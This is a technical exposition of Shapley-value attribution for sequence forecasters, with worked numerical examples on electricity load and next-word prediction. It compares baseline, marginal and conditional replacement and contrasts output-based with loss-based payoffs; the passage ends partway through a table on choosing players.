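# Shapley-value attribution for sequence forecasters: crediting inputs for a forecast or its error, the cost, and the limits of trust

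## Shapley values and sequence forecasters: the background

A sequence forecaster predicts later values or events in a sequence from earlier ones. A grid operator uses one to predict electricity demand, a hospital might use one to predict a patient's next diagnosis, and a language model that outputs the next word of a text is also one. Many of these models are neural networks with so many parameters that nobody can tell from the parameters why a forecast is high or low. Shapley-value attribution, a common way around this difficulty, treats the model's inputs as players in a cooperative game and splits one forecast among them. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of joint work.

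### The forecaster and its inputs

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) forecast electricity demand in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, using hourly load data from TransnetBW, a German transmission system operator. (SHAP is a name for Shapley values applied to models.) Their models take in one week of hourly values for seven variables and forecast the load for each of the 168 hours of the next week. The variables are load, hour of day, day of the week, month, a holiday marker, temperature and precipitation. The models also receive all of these except load for the coming week, with after-the-fact weather data used in place of a weather forecast. Each forecast therefore has 168 × 7 + 168 × 6 = 2,184 input values.

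A forecaster is a function $f$ that turns a table of $T$ past time steps by $M$ variables into $H$ future values. $T$ is the length of the input window, and $H$ is the forecast horizon in time steps. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) calls each entry in the table an input cell. A cell holds one variable at one past time step, such as the temperature at 11 p.m. last Tuesday. Each future value has its own attribution, so a week of hourly forecasts needs 168 explanations, and the same cell may raise the forecast for one hour and lower it for another.

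### Dividing one forecast among its inputs

Shapley's rule needs three ingredients. The players are the units that receive credit: single cells, whole variables, or groups of either. A coalition is any set of players that one keeps while treating the rest as absent. The payoff $v(S)$ is the number that goes with coalition $S$, here the forecast for one chosen hour when the model has only the inputs in $S$. (The payoff can also be the negative error of the forecast, which answers a different question.)

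Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chosen hour is 6 p.m. on Thursday, a cold holiday. The three players are last week's load, the temperature and the holiday marker.

| Inputs kept | Forecast (MW) |
|---|---|
| none | 6,000 |
| load | 6,600 |
| temperature | 6,300 |
| holiday | 5,700 |
| load, temperature | 6,780 |
| load, holiday | 6,000 |
| temperature, holiday | 5,940 |
| all three | 6,240 |

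The full forecast is 240 MW above the forecast with no inputs, and Shapley's rule divides those 240 MW among the inputs. The load's contribution depends on when it is added. Adding it first raises the forecast by 600 MW, while adding it after the other two raises it by only 300 MW. Shapley's rule therefore adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and credits each input with the average change it makes.

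| Order of entry | Load | Temperature | Holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| load, temperature, holiday | +600 | +180 | −540 |
| load, holiday, temperature | +600 | +240 | −600 |
| temperature, load, holiday | +480 | +300 | −540 |
| temperature, holiday, load | +300 | +300 | −360 |
| holiday, load, temperature | +300 | +240 | −300 |
| holiday, temperature, load | +300 | +240 | −300 |
| **Average** | **+430** | **+250** | **−440** |

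For $n$ players, write $P_i^R$ for the set of players that enter before player $i$ in order $R$. The Shapley value of $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right].$$

Many orders produce the same comparison, because the change depends on which players came first and not on how they lined up. If the set $S$ came before $i$, its members could have entered in $|S|!$ ways and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. Collecting equal terms gives the second form, a weighted sum over the coalitions that leave $i$ out:

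$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all players. With three players the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For the load that means 600/3 + 480/6 + 300/6 + 300/3 = 430, as in the table. The sum runs over a number of coalitions that doubles with every added player, which is why real applications estimate it.

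Why this average and not some other? The usual defence is that four properties, the axioms, pin it down, and that no other rule has all four:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the payoff with all inputs minus the payoff with none.
- Symmetry: if two players cause the same change whenever either joins a coalition containing neither, they receive the same value.
- Null player: a player that changes no coalition's payoff receives zero.
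- Additivity: if one payoff is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two.

The table of orders shows efficiency. The steps in each row lead from the empty coalition to the full one, so every row adds up to 240, and so do the averages. Additivity is useful in forecasting. For example, if the payoff is Thursday's total demand, the temperature's credit is the sum of its credits for the 24 hours.

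Simpler scores may not add up to the total being explained. Leave-one-out scores each input by the change when it alone is removed from the full set. Here it gives the load +300 MW, the temperature +240 MW and the holiday −540 MW, which add up to zero instead of the 240 MW to be explained.

### What would the forecaster predict without this input?

The eight payoffs above assumed that the forecaster can run with some of its inputs missing. An ordinary forecaster expects a complete table of inputs. If the temperature is removed, it either returns an error or treats whatever is in the empty column as a temperature. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default". Someone first has to build the game by defining a payoff for each subset of inputs.

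*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) formally states the conditions such a construction must satisfy. It is a function of the input and the set $S$ of kept players. It must agree with the original model when $S$ contains every player, and its output must not depend on the values of the absent inputs. Many functions meet these conditions, and the paper catalogues more than a dozen conventions from existing explanation methods. In practice, most attributions for forecasters use one of four conventions.

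A **fixed baseline** replaces every absent input with a constant, often its mean over the training data, as Zhao and colleagues do. Each payoff then takes one run of the model. The weakness is the choice of constant, because an input equal to its baseline always gets zero credit. In an example from Hertel and colleagues, a holiday marker whose baseline is an ordinary day gets zero credit on every ordinary day. They find no sensible baseline for the day of the week, because the possible sequences of weekdays are equally common and a week of seven Mondays does not exist. A baseline of zero is no more neutral than any other number. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the attribution for being male is 0 under one coding of the gender variable and −10 under the reverse coding, for the same person and an equivalent model.

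**Marginal replacement.** Draw the absent inputs from the training data without regard to the inputs that stay, run the model on each such hybrid, and average:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the kept values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the randomly drawn rest. The result equals the average of many fixed-baseline attributions, one per drawn row, so it doesn't depend on a single constant baseline. But combining kept and drawn values can produce absurd inputs, and Hertel and colleagues mention 30°C in winter and a Monday midnight followed immediately by a Friday noon. The forecaster's training data contained nothing like these inputs, so its output on them may be arbitrary. One repair is to fill in an absent day of load with 24 consecutive values from another day. The curve is then smooth within the day but may still not fit the days around it.

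**Conditional replacement.** Fill in only values that are plausible given the inputs that stay:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

Keeping a January date now rules out a heatwave. But nobody has the required distributions, one for each coalition, and they are hard to estimate. The obvious method, averaging over past cases that match the kept values exactly, fails when values rarely repeat. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a case in which none of the input values occurs anywhere else in the data. Keeping any one input then leaves a single matching case, the one being explained. The first player to enter therefore gets credit for the whole change, and averaged over all orders, every player gets equal credit whatever the model does. Loads measured in fractions of a megawatt rarely repeat, so a forecaster would have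 this problem. Practitioners instead assume a convenient distribution such as the Gaussian, fit a generative model that produces plausible fill-ins, or train a second network to reproduce the forecaster's output from partial inputs. All of these estimates are generally biased, and they are hard to check because the true expectation is unknown outside simple synthetic cases.

**A model trained to accept missing inputs.** When Hertel and colleagues train their own forecaster, SHAPformer, each past day of load and each other variable has a 50% chance of being absent from any given example, so the network learns to forecast from whatever remains. To compute a payoff afterwards, one blocks the absent inputs inside the network and runs it, without needing fill-in values. On the TransnetBW data, SHAPformer was slightly less accurate than a standard model of the same type, with a root mean squared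 error of 265.9 MW against 263.1 MW. If training minimises squared error, the output for a coalition approximates the expected outcome given the kept inputs, so this approach is close to conditional replacement. It cannot be used to explain an existing forecaster that was not trained this way.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) for Shapley values under the conditional definition of the payoff. But their practical estimators treat the inputs as independent, and Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, found that almost all the software they reviewed computes only marginal values.

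### The duplicated input

A two-input example shows how much the choice matters. Let the model be $\hat y = x_1$. A second input, $x_2$, always equals $x_1$ in the data, but the model ignores it. In the case to explain, both inputs are 1, and each has a mean of 0. The forecast is therefore 1, the forecast with no inputs is 0, and there is one unit of credit to divide.

| Inputs kept | Payoff, marginal | Payoff, conditional |
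|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Under marginal replacement, $x_1$ still varies around its mean when $x_2$ is kept, so the payoff stays at 0. Under conditional replacement, $x_2 = 1$ forces the fill-in for $x_1$ to be 1, so the payoff is 1. With marginal payoffs, $x_1$ makes the whole change in both orders of entry, and the credits are (1, 0). With conditional payoffs, whichever input enters first makes the whole change, and the credits are (1/2, 1/2).

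Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, but their inputs are 0 or 1 with mean 1/2, so their credits are half as large. The effect grows with the number of copies. With 24 identical inputs, conditional replacement would give 1/24 of the credit to the one input the model uses and 23/24 to the inputs it does not use. Neighbouring hours of a load curve are similar enough for this to be a concern in a long input window, though they are not exact copies.

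The split (1/2, 1/2) satisfies the null-player axiom, because the axiom concerns the payoff, and in the conditional game $x_2$ changes the payoff from 0 to 1 when it enters first. The split violates a different requirement, that an input on which the model does not depend should get zero. Sundararajan and Najmi state this requirement as an axiom about the model and show that violations occur in practice. In a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten variables, conditional attributions gave all seven some credit. They conclude that the many ways of setting up the game leave the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little strong, since the result holds once a payoff is chosen. But the axioms don't determine which payoff to choose, so they give no basis for preferring (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) or the reverse.

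### True to the model, true to the data

The names now used for the two answers come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). The credits (1, 0) are true to the model because they describe how the function $f$ uses its inputs, and $f$ does not depend on $x_2$. The credits (1/2, 1/2) are true to the data because someone who learned $x_2$ would know the forecast as well as someone who learned $x_1$.

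The paper argues that the right choice depends on the purpose, and gives an example for each. In the first, loan applicants want to know what to change to get a loan. Using a model trained on data from the lending site LendingClub, the paper set each applicant's highest-ranked variables to their means, one after another, and tracked the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much further with marginal rankings. This result nearly follows from the setup, because the model was linear in the log odds of default. In a linear model with coefficient $\beta_i$, the marginal value of an input is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the input's mean, and setting the input to its mean subtracts exactly that amount from the model's output.

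In the second case, a search for genes, the researchers simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real expression data from leukaemia patients. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional rankings recovered more of the 40 because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. Marginal rankings achieved the same with a less sparse model, which shares its weight among correlated genes. Changing the model can therefore achieve some of what changing the attribution rule does.

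Others think one side is right. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement on causal grounds. They argue that the number in the temperature column causes the forecast, and the temperature outside does not. Setting that number by hand leaves the other columns unchanged, so averaging over them without conditioning correctly describes the experiment. On this view, marginal replacement is not a crude approximation to conditional replacement, and it is a mistake to try to improve it by making it more conditional. Jullum and colleagues defend conditional replacement, arguing that an average over input combinations that never occur has little practical relevance and can mislead badly when inputs depend strongly on one another.

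The causal argument seems like common sense to me for someone debugging a forecaster, because they are asking about the function, and crediting a column it doesn't use would lead them to look in the wrong place.

Conditional values are better for checking whether a forecaster relies on a variable indirectly. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditional values still gave the index credit because it correlates with variables that the model did use. If the excluded variable were a protected one, such as ethnicity, that credit would be a useful warning.

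The two rules agree when the inputs are independent of one another, and only then, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The inputs to a sequence forecaster are almost never independent, because forecasting relies on earlier values carrying information about later ones. An attribution for a forecast is therefore incomplete without a statement of how the absent inputs were filled in.

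Hertel and colleagues claim that SHAPformer avoids the dilemma and is true to both. They reason that a network trained with randomly missing inputs has to learn to forecast from $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is missing, so credit to $x_2$ describes something the network does. This is reasonable, but such a network could still ignore $x_2$ whenever both inputs are present, as they are in everyday use, and the even split would not show it.

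### Attention weights and training data

Two other things go by similar names, and the first is attention. Many current forecasters are Transformers, neural networks whose layers repeatedly replace each position of the sequence with a weighted average over other positions. The weights in those averages are called attention weights, and people often plot them to show which inputs mattered, a practice that Hertel and colleagues describe as controversial. The weights in each average are never negative and add up to one, so they cannot show that the cold raised a forecast while the holiday lowered it. They also don't add up to the forecast or to any change in it. To attribute a forecast, SHAPformer shuts inputs out by setting attention weights to zero, then calculates the attribution from the resulting change in the forecast.

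The second use, called data valuation, assigns credit to training data. The formula is the same, but the players are the examples the model learned from, and the payoff is typically the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of them. Data valuation could show which past years of records made the load forecaster good at predicting holidays. Input attribution instead takes the trained model as given and divides Thursday's 240 MW among the numbers fed into it that day.

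## Attributing the forecast or attributing its error

In the load example, the cold raised Thursday's forecast by 250 MW. This moved the forecast in the right direction if the load at 6 p.m. turned out to be 6,500 MW, but in the wrong direction if it turned out to be 5,900 MW. The cold gets the same 250 MW of credit in both cases, because the payoff was the forecast, which does not depend on what happened afterwards. To credit inputs for accuracy, we keep Shapley's rule and change the payoff.

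### Two payoffs for one forecast

Write $\hat y_S$ for the forecast with the inputs in $S$ kept and the rest absent, and $y$ for the value that later occurred. Output-based attribution uses the forecast as the payoff, and loss-based attribution uses the negative loss, here the negative squared error:

$$v_{\text{out}}(S) = \hat y_S, \qquad v_{\text{loss}}(S) = -(y - \hat y_S)^2.$$

A positive output-based value means that the input raised the forecast, averaged over the orders of entry, and a negative one means that the input lowered it. Neither sign shows whether the input made the forecast more accurate. A loss-based value is positive if the input made the forecast more accurate and negative if the input made it less accurate. Output-based values are in megawatts, and loss-based values are in squared megawatts.

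Since $v_{\text{loss}}$ depends on the outcome $y$, nobody can compute it until $y$ is known. That takes a day for a day-ahead load forecast, but can take fifteen years for a forecast of whether a patient will die within fifteen years.

Suppose a forecaster computes $\hat y = 0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. When $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = -5$, the forecast is 4. The table gives the forecast for each coalition and the loss payoff under three possible outcomes.

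| Inputs kept | Forecast | Loss payoff if $y=7$ | Loss payoff if $y=2$ | Loss payoff if $y=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −49 | −4 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 6 | −1 | −16 | −36 |
| $x_2$ | −2 | −81 | −16 | −4 |
| both | 4 | −9 | −4 | −16 |

With two players, each value is the average of two changes. If the outcome is 7, adding $x_1$ first improves the payoff from −49 to −1, a gain of 48. Adding it second improves the payoff from −81 to −9, a gain of 72, so its value is 60.

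| Attribution | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based, any outcome | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Loss-based, outcome 7 | 60 | −20 | 40 |
| Loss-based, outcome 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss-based, outcome 0 | −24 | 8 | −16 |

When the outcome is 7, the forecast is too low, so $x_1$ reduced the error by raising the forecast and $x_2$ increased it by lowering the forecast. When the outcome is 0, the forecast with no inputs was already exact, so $x_1$ introduced an error by moving the forecast away from 0, and $x_2$ moved it part of the way back.

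The attributions sum to 40 because squared error falls from 49 with no inputs to 9 with all of them. "Attributing the error" is therefore a slightly misleading phrase, since Shapley's rule divides this change in error among the inputs and leaves the final error of 9 unattributed.

An input can get zero loss-based credit even when removing it would make the forecast much worse, as both inputs do for outcome 2. The forecast misses by 2 with both inputs and by 2 with neither, so the total credit to divide is zero. But removing either input alone would raise the squared error from 4 to 16. Each input raises the squared error by 12 when it enters first and lowers it by 12 when it enters second, so its average contribution is zero.

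### A scaling rule for linear forecasters

In each loss-based row above, the values are the output-based values multiplied by a single number, which is 10, 0 and −4 respectively. That number is the error (outcome minus forecast) with all inputs absent plus the actual error, which gives 7 + 3, 2 − 2 and 0 − 4.

This holds for any linear forecaster with a fixed baseline and squared loss. In such a model, restoring input $i$ changes the forecast by the same amount $q_i$ whatever else is present, so $q_i$ is its output-based value. If the error just before the restoration is $e$, the error just after is $e - q_i$, and the payoff changes by

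$$e^2 - (e - q_i)^2 = q_i\,[\,e + (e - q_i)\,].$$

The change is $q_i$ times the sum of the errors before and after. It remains to average that sum over all orders of entry, which is easiest if one pairs each order with its reverse. Let $A$ be the total push from the inputs that enter before $i$ and $B$ the total push from those that enter after it. In the reverse order, $A$ and $B$ trade places. With $e_\varnothing$ for the error with all inputs absent and $e_N$ for the actual error, $e_\varnothing - e_N = A + B + q_i$. Over the two orders, the errors before and after add up to

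$$(e_\varnothing - A) + (e_\varnothing - A - q_i) + (e_\varnothing - B) + (e_\varnothing - B - q_i) = 2(e_\varnothing + e_N).$$

That is $e_\varnothing + e_N$ per order, for every pair of orders, and so

$$\phi_i^{\text{loss}} = \phi_i^{\text{out}} \times (e_\varnothing + e_N).$$

For a single linear forecast, then, the outcome contributes one number that all inputs share. Loss-based values therefore rank the inputs in the same order as output-based values, in the reverse order, or not at all. They distinguish inputs by their relation to the outcome only when averaged over many forecasts, because the shared number changes from one forecast to the next. An input has a positive average if it tends to push the forecast up when the outcome turns out high.

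The rule can fail for nonlinear models. If the forecaster becomes $\hat y = 0.6x_1 + 0.04x_1x_2$ and the inputs stay the same, the forecast is still 4, but $x_2$ now has an effect only when $x_1$ is present. The four forecasts are 0, 6, 0 and 4, and the output-based values are 5 and −1. If the outcome is 2, the rule predicts loss-based values of 0 and 0, but the true values are −6 and +6. This is because $x_2$ lowers the forecast only after $x_1$ has raised it to 6, so lowering it reduces the error. Squared loss weights each change in the forecast by the errors before and after it. In a nonlinear model, the size of the change can vary with those errors, so multiplying their averages no longer gives the right answer.

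The rule also requires squared loss. If the original linear forecaster is scored by absolute error and the outcome is 0, the loss-based values are −4 and 0, which are not proportional to the forecast-based values of 6 and −2.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) applies the same scaling to nonlinear models as a fast approximation. The method treats the loss as one more model at the end of a chain and multiplies each output-based value by the change in loss divided by the change in output. For squared loss and one baseline, that ratio is $-(e_\varnothing + e_N)$, with a minus sign because the method attributes the loss rather than its negative. In the nonlinear example, this would give both inputs zero, while the exact values are −6 and +6. The method averages over many baselines, each with its own ratio, which probably reduces the error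 without eliminating it.

### Log-loss and the next word

A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The usual loss is the log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. The loss-based payoff is therefore

$$v_{\text{loss}}(S) = \log p_S(y),$$

where $p_S$ is the model's distribution when only the inputs in $S$ are present. Someone who wants to explain the output picks a token $k$ and can use $\log p_S(k)$ as the payoff. When $k$ is the token that occurred, the two payoffs are the same function, so the attributions coincide. For every other token they differ.

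In this invented example, a model continues a weather bulletin, and the players are two words in the prompt, "cold" and "cloudy". The credits use base-2 logarithms, so a credit of 1 means the word doubled the probability on average.

| Next word | Neither | "cold" | "cloudy" | Both | Credit to "cold" | Credit to "cloudy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1 | +1 |
| rain | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1 | +1 |
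| sun | 5/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | −1.32 |

The model favours "snow". If the bulletin continues with "snow", the loss-based values are the first row, which also explains why the model favoured that word. If it continues with "rain", they are the second row, which shows that "cold" misled the model and "cloudy" helped it. No single multiplier turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1), so the scaling rule has no counterpart here. One can compute the whole table before the next word arrives, and that word then determines which row applies.

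The match requires log-probabilities for both payoffs, and many studies of language models use other payoffs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which credits retrieved documents for each word of a generated answer, uses the probability itself. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) uses the log-odds, because probabilities hardly change when a model is nearly certain. In its example, two redundant cues support a prediction, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

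Under log-loss, a confident model's inputs get little credit when the model is right and a large penalty when it is wrong. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If the favoured one is right, restoring that cue raises the log-probability of the correct answer by about 0.05 (in natural logarithms). If the other one is right, restoring the cue lowers it by about 1.65.

When a model writes the text itself, each token's log-probability shows how strongly the inputs supported the model's choice, not whether that choice was correct. Loss-based attribution therefore needs text from outside the model or a known correct answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token by the log-ratio of the response's probability with and without that token, which is a leave-one-out score, not a Shapley value. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit for a generated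 search answer among its sources, states that the credits explain the displayed answer and not the reference answer.

Some payoffs look like losses but don't need the actual outcome. Covert and colleagues list several in *Explaining by Removing*, including the loss between the forecast from partial inputs and the forecast from all of them. In the worked example, this means treating the full forecast, 4, as the outcome, which gives squared-loss values of 24 and −8. An input gets credit for bringing the forecast closer to its final value, whether or not that value is accurate. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses a related payoff for models that take both pictures and text. It measures how far the next-token distribution is from the one the model gives on text alone, so it doesn't require the correct answer.

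### From whole datasets to single cells

The best-known loss-based method is SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Its payoff is the reduction in average loss over a whole dataset:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat y_\varnothing, Y)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat y_S, Y)\right],$$

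where $\ell$ is the loss. Each input gets a single value for the dataset. By additivity, that value is the average of the input's loss-based values over the individual cases. If the three outcomes in the worked example were equally common, $x_1$ would get (60 + 0 − 24)/3 = 12 and $x_2$ would get −4.

When the model is optimal, the loss is log-loss and absent inputs are filled in by conditional replacement, the payoff in SAGE is the mutual information between the kept inputs and the outcome, which is how much knowing those inputs reduces uncertainty about the outcome. An input's SAGE value is then the information it adds to what the others already provide, averaged over coalitions, and it can't be negative. A clearly negative value on a large held-out dataset therefore suggests that the model misuses the input, but it could also be an artefact of marginal replacement, which Covert and colleagues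 use in their computations for practical reasons.

To test the method, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of the inputs and correlated each model's loss with the total credit of the inputs it had. On a dataset of bike-sharing demand, the correlation was 0.98. But permutation testing, which shuffles one input at a time and records the rise in loss, also reached 0.98, and across five datasets SAGE's correlation was never more than 0.003 higher. SAGE did much better in some cases than retraining with one input left out. On breast cancer data, that method's correlation was only −0.04, compared with 0.86 for SAGE, probably because related genes can make up for any single missing one.

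SAGE is still in use, for example in the R package *xplainfi* (2026). It also inherits the duplicated-input problem, which *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects to.

Loss-based attribution requires a choice that output-based attribution does not. When absent inputs take many random values, one can average the forecasts and then compute the loss, as SAGE does, or compute the loss for each draw and average the losses. Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2022) average the losses in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*. For squared error, this adds the variance of the random forecasts to the error, so an input receives extra credit for reducing that variance when it is restored. If the two inputs in the worked example are independent, with mean 0 and variance 25, and the outcome is 7, averaging the losses gives 69 and −16 instead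 of 60 and −20. Even an $x_1$ exactly at its mean would get 9, although its output-based value is zero.

For a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, Hué and colleagues derive a simple formula for the credit that input $j$ receives for $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains:

$$\phi_j = \frac{2\hat\beta_j\,\sigma_{y,x_j}}{\sigma_y^2}.$$

The coefficient $\hat\beta_j$ comes from the training data, while the covariance $\sigma_{y,x_j}$ and the outcome's variance $\sigma_y^2$ come from the test data. If the relationship between the input and the outcome has reversed since training, the credit turns negative, but the output-based value of any given forecast does not change.

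They also compared the two kinds of attribution on 7,440 car loans, using a model that predicts default from ten inputs. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The loan amount received around 40% of the credit for beating chance but only 28% of the output-based credit. The car's price had an output-based share more than twice its performance-based share. Part of these gaps may come from how the shares are calculated, since the output-based shares use absolute values and the performance-based ones keep their signs.

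A single value per input is a poor fit for a sequence forecaster, in which each variable appears at many past times and affects many future ones. TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues (October 2026), applies the loss payoff without averaging it over a dataset. For input window $n$, horizon step $h$ and target variable $k$, the payoff is

$$v_{n,h,k}(S) = -\left(Y_{n,h,k} - \hat Y_{n,h,k}|_S\right)^2,$$

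where $S$ is a set of input cells and every absent cell takes its variable's training mean. The result is one value $\phi_{n,h,k}(t,i)$ for every combination of window, horizon step, target and input cell, where $t$ is the past time step and $i$ the variable. On their weather data, with 14 variables, 24 past hours and 24 future hours, one window has 336 cells and therefore 8,064 values for a single target.

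To make this readable, they average the absolute values into two profiles:

$$g_i(t) = \text{mean}_{n,h,k}\,|\phi_{n,h,k}(t,i)|, \qquad D_i(h) = \text{mean}_{t,n,k}\,|\phi_{n,h,k}(t,i)|.$$

The first, the "when" profile, shows at which past times variable $i$ matters. The second, the "how much" profile, shows how the variable's influence changes as the forecast reaches further ahead. Zhao and colleagues call the method retrospective because it explains errors after they occur.

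Taking absolute values discards the distinction between helping and hurting, which is the reason for using a loss payoff. Over two forecasts from the worked example, one with outcome 7 and one with outcome 0, $x_2$ gets −20 and 8. Its signed average is −6, so it hurts on balance, but its absolute average is 14, which looks like a modest contribution. Absolute values also break efficiency, since the two inputs' absolute averages add up to 56 while the average improvement in squared error was only 12. Zhao and colleagues do keep the signs when they rank cells for deletion tests.

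### Swapping the payoff in TempShap

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the choice of payoff matters in practice by recomputing their profiles with the forecast itself as the payoff, for nine pairs of dataset and model. The datasets covered weather, the oil temperature of an electricity transformer, and exchange rates. The models were a recurrent network, a Transformer and a linear model called DLinear. For each pair they calculated the average lag, which is the mean position in the 24-step input window, weighted by the "when" profile.

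The average lag moved by at most 0.3 steps. The top-ranked variable changed in one pair, DLinear on exchange rates. They conclude that the profiles "do not hinge on the choice of v".

That is fair for these profiles, but the check is weaker than it sounds because the scaling rule nearly guarantees the result for the three DLinear pairs. Within one forecast, the loss-based values are the output-based values multiplied by the same number in every cell, so each past time has the same share of absolute credit under both payoffs. Only the weight of each forecast in the average can change, and the change in all three average lags rounds to 0.0. This reweighting can still reorder the variables, which presumably explains the one change at the top.

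The average lag is also a coarse summary, because a profile could change shape a good deal without changing its average. Most of the profiles are nearly flat, and the nine reported averages lie between 11.4 and 14.3, while a perfectly flat profile over 24 steps has an average lag of 11.5. But filling in absent cells conditionally, instead of with means, shifted the average by 3.0 steps for the recurrent network on exchange rates, so its stability under the payoff swap is still somewhat informative.

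The larger gap in the check is that the profiles drop signs, and the two payoffs differ most in which inputs they mark as positive and which as negative. Zhao and colleagues also tried $R^2$ over the whole dataset as the payoff, and the average lag then moved by up to 1.2 steps. This is probably because $R^2$ pools the forecasts before absolute values are taken, so a cell that helps some forecasts and hurts others loses credit through cancellation. Either payoff will probably do for finding roughly when a variable matters, but the two aren't interchangeable for finding whether it helped.

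### Which payoff to use

The output-based payoff is the right one for explaining a decision, because it is available when someone makes the decision and its values add up to the number they acted on. Whether a refused loan applicant's score later proves accurate is a separate matter. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes another such case at JPMorgan Chase. When a bank's credit-loss forecast changes between two runs, staff have to explain the difference. Mei and Lin treat the changed data, economic scenarios and assumptions as players and divide the gap between the two forecasts among them, which doesn't require knowing the actual losses.

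**Debugging.** After a bad forecast, loss-based values show which inputs made it worse, and output-based values show which direction each input pushed it. For a linear model, loss-based values add little if you already know the output-based values and whether the forecast was too high or too low. For a nonlinear model they can add a lot, as with the −6 and +6 above. A single forecast is weak evidence because the outcome depends partly on chance, which no input could have predicted. An input can receive a negative value for pushing in a direction that was sensible at the time, so it is better to look for inputs that repeatedly make forecasts worse.

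Loss-based values can help monitor a deployed model by revealing faults that the overall error hides. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap was not apparent in the average error, but the loss-based values for the room 6 input shifted abruptly when it occurred. Plots of these values also revealed a real fault that had gone unnoticed, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records.

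Chen and colleagues planted a similar error in a mortality model by recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms for the last four years of their survey data. The output-based values for weight were skewed but kept their general shape. The loss-based values revealed the error among people who died but not among survivors. The model predicts lower risk at higher weights, so for survivors the inflated weights moved its predictions closer to the correct answer and happened to improve the loss.

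The main drawback of attributing error is having to wait for outcomes. Output-based values are available at once, and *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* averaged them over successive periods to follow changes in emergency admissions during COVID-19. A shift in these averages shows that the inputs' effects on the predictions have changed, but not whether the predictions got worse. Where outcomes arrive steadily, *iSAGE* (2023) updates SAGE values with each new case.

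**Selecting inputs** calls for loss-based values on data the model did not train on. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, warns that most uses of SHAP in macroeconomic forecasting explain the model on its own training sample, where an input can look important because the model has fit noise. Loss-based values have the same weakness on training data, since fitting noise lowers the training error.

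Even on new data, the values describe the existing model. A negative value means that the input made this model's forecasts worse, but dropping the input usually means training another model, which may use the remaining inputs differently. Redundant inputs cause another problem. *Regression markets and application to energy forecasting* (2021) proposes paying the sellers of data for energy forecasts according to their Shapley share of the reduction in out-of-sample loss. Two sellers with identical data would receive equal payments, although the buyer needs data from only one of them.

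## Choosing what receives credit: groups, time order and fed-back forecasts

After choosing a payoff, we still have to choose the players. The Thursday load example used three whole variables as players, whereas TempShap credits each hour of each variable separately. This choice determines how detailed the attribution is. It can also change the total credit the same inputs receive, even with the same forecaster and payoff.

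### Cells, time steps, variables and blocks

The models of Hertel and colleagues take in 168 past hourly values of seven variables. There are several ways to cut that window into players:

| Player | Number of players | The credit can show | The credit cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell: one variable at one hour | 1,176 | which variable mattered at which hour | patterns that span many cells, each with a tiny share |
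| Time step: all variables at one hour | 168 | which hours mattered | which variable mattered |
| Variable: its whole week | 7 | which variable mattered | when it mattered |
| Time window: all variables on one day | 7 | which days mattered | which variable or hour mattered |
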